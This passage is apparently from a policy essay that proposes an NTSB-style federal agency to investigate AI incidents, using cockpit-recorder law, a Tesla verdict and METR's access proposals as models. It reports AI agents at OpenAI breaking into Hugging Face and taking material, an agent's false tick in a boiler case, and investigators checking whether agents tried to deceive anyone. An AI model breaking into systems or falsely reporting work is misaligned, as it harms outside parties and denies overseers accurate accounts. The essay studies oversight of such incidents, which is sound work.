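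In August 2025, a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The victims' lawyers had told the jury about the missing data, but the jury did not give reasons for its verdict, so nobody can tell how much the missing data affected it.

The plaintiffs could disprove Tesla's answer because they had the car. The heating firm has nothing comparable to examine, because the reasoning never left the creator's servers in readable form. An encrypted block on the association's computer, or a hash lodged with an outsider before the dispute, could not restore a deleted transcript, but it would show that one had existed, so a court could reject a claim to the contrary.

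### What happens to a cockpit recording

Courts obtain records to settle a particular dispute, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States, obtains them to find out what happened and prevent a repeat. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony and test parts of the aircraft.

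A cockpit voice recording raises the same difficulty as a chain of thought, since it may contain the best evidence of why the crew acted as they did, mixed with private remarks. NTSB investigators retrieve the recording, and a small group of specialists transcribes it. Federal law bars the NTSB from publishing the audio but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, normally when it releases its main factual reports. Someone who sues over the crash can get more only if a judge reviews the material privately and decides that the published part is not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict how the additional material is used.

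Under these rules, the public agency, not the airline, decides which words are relevant. An equivalent agency for AI agents would read the complete trace, publish the lines that explain a harmful action, and withhold tenants' medical details and the creator's training methods.

Even strong legal powers cannot recover a record that no longer exists. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. Boeing had no documents on the panel's removal at its factory, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage of the work. Any agency investigating AI incidents would depend on rules about what creators must record and how long they must keep it.

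### An investigator for AI incidents

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes a proposal by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI for Congress to create a federal body modeled on the NTSB. They point out that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. The new body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. It would investigate only after a defined trigger, limit its investigation to the incident, and protect certain confidential information.

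In July, METR urged creators to log all incidents of this kind and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would establish which models took part, what safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning changed and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause in training and test whether the creator's planned fix would remove it.

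METR's list of the access this requires goes beyond what it later received at OpenAI:

| Access METR proposed | What METR and Redwood had at OpenAI | Closest power of the NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI retrieved | Can demand records and recordings |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered questions voluntarily | Can compel testimony |
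| Running all the models involved | Not possible for the main research model | Can test aircraft parts |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope | Can inspect maintenance and factory records |
| Retraining without some of the data, if possible | None | No close equivalent |

An ordinary subpoena covers the first two rows fairly well, but a law for AI incidents would have to specify the others. The right to read a transcript does not automatically include the right to run the model. The law would also have to require the creator to keep a working copy after an incident, in secure storage if the model is dangerous.

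Public databases cannot replace such investigations because, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), companies contribute to them voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as the chain of thought. The paper divides possible causes into features of the system (such as its training data), circumstances (such as malicious instructions on a web page), and errors in the agent's reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). In the boiler case, a database entry would record the false tick, but readers could not tell which of these kinds of cause led to it.

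Cost is a serious objection. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and retraining a large model without some of its data could cost far more than reading transcripts. The NTSB has about 400 staff and a budget of roughly $140 million a year. An AI agency could start smaller if it fully investigated only a few incidents. METR suggests narrower initial investigations to establish the basic facts quickly, and these would often be enough. But a federal agency would not investigate a wasted boiler appointment, so victims of small harms would still depend on contracts, complaints and courts.

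Finding experts would be harder than finding money, because most people who understand the leading models work for their creators or hope to. One partial solution is the NTSB's practice of letting manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff to the fact-finding, while excluding their lawyers and writing the conclusions itself. In June 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering in the Alaska Airlines investigation because the company had shared unpublished details with journalists. An AI agency could use OpenAI's engineers on similar terms if it had enough experts of its own to notice the engineers' mistakes.

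The hardest objection is that people become less candid when their words may end up in court. Engineers might stop writing down their worries, and a creator might monitor fewer runs so that it has less to disclose. In its subpoena, for example, Alabama asked OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. That could lead investigators to valuable witnesses, but it also makes the employer list its internal critics. Three weeks before the subpoena, the attorneys general had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

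Aviation law handles this by separating the facts of a crash from the official judgement about its cause. People suing for damages may not use the NTSB's report on the probable cause as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Employees can therefore discuss what went wrong with less fear that the agency's conclusion will decide a lawsuit, though their statements of fact may still affect it. Under the same rule, Hugging Face could have shown a court when the agents broke in, what they took and which warnings OpenAI had missed, but it would have had to argue for itself that OpenAI was to blame.
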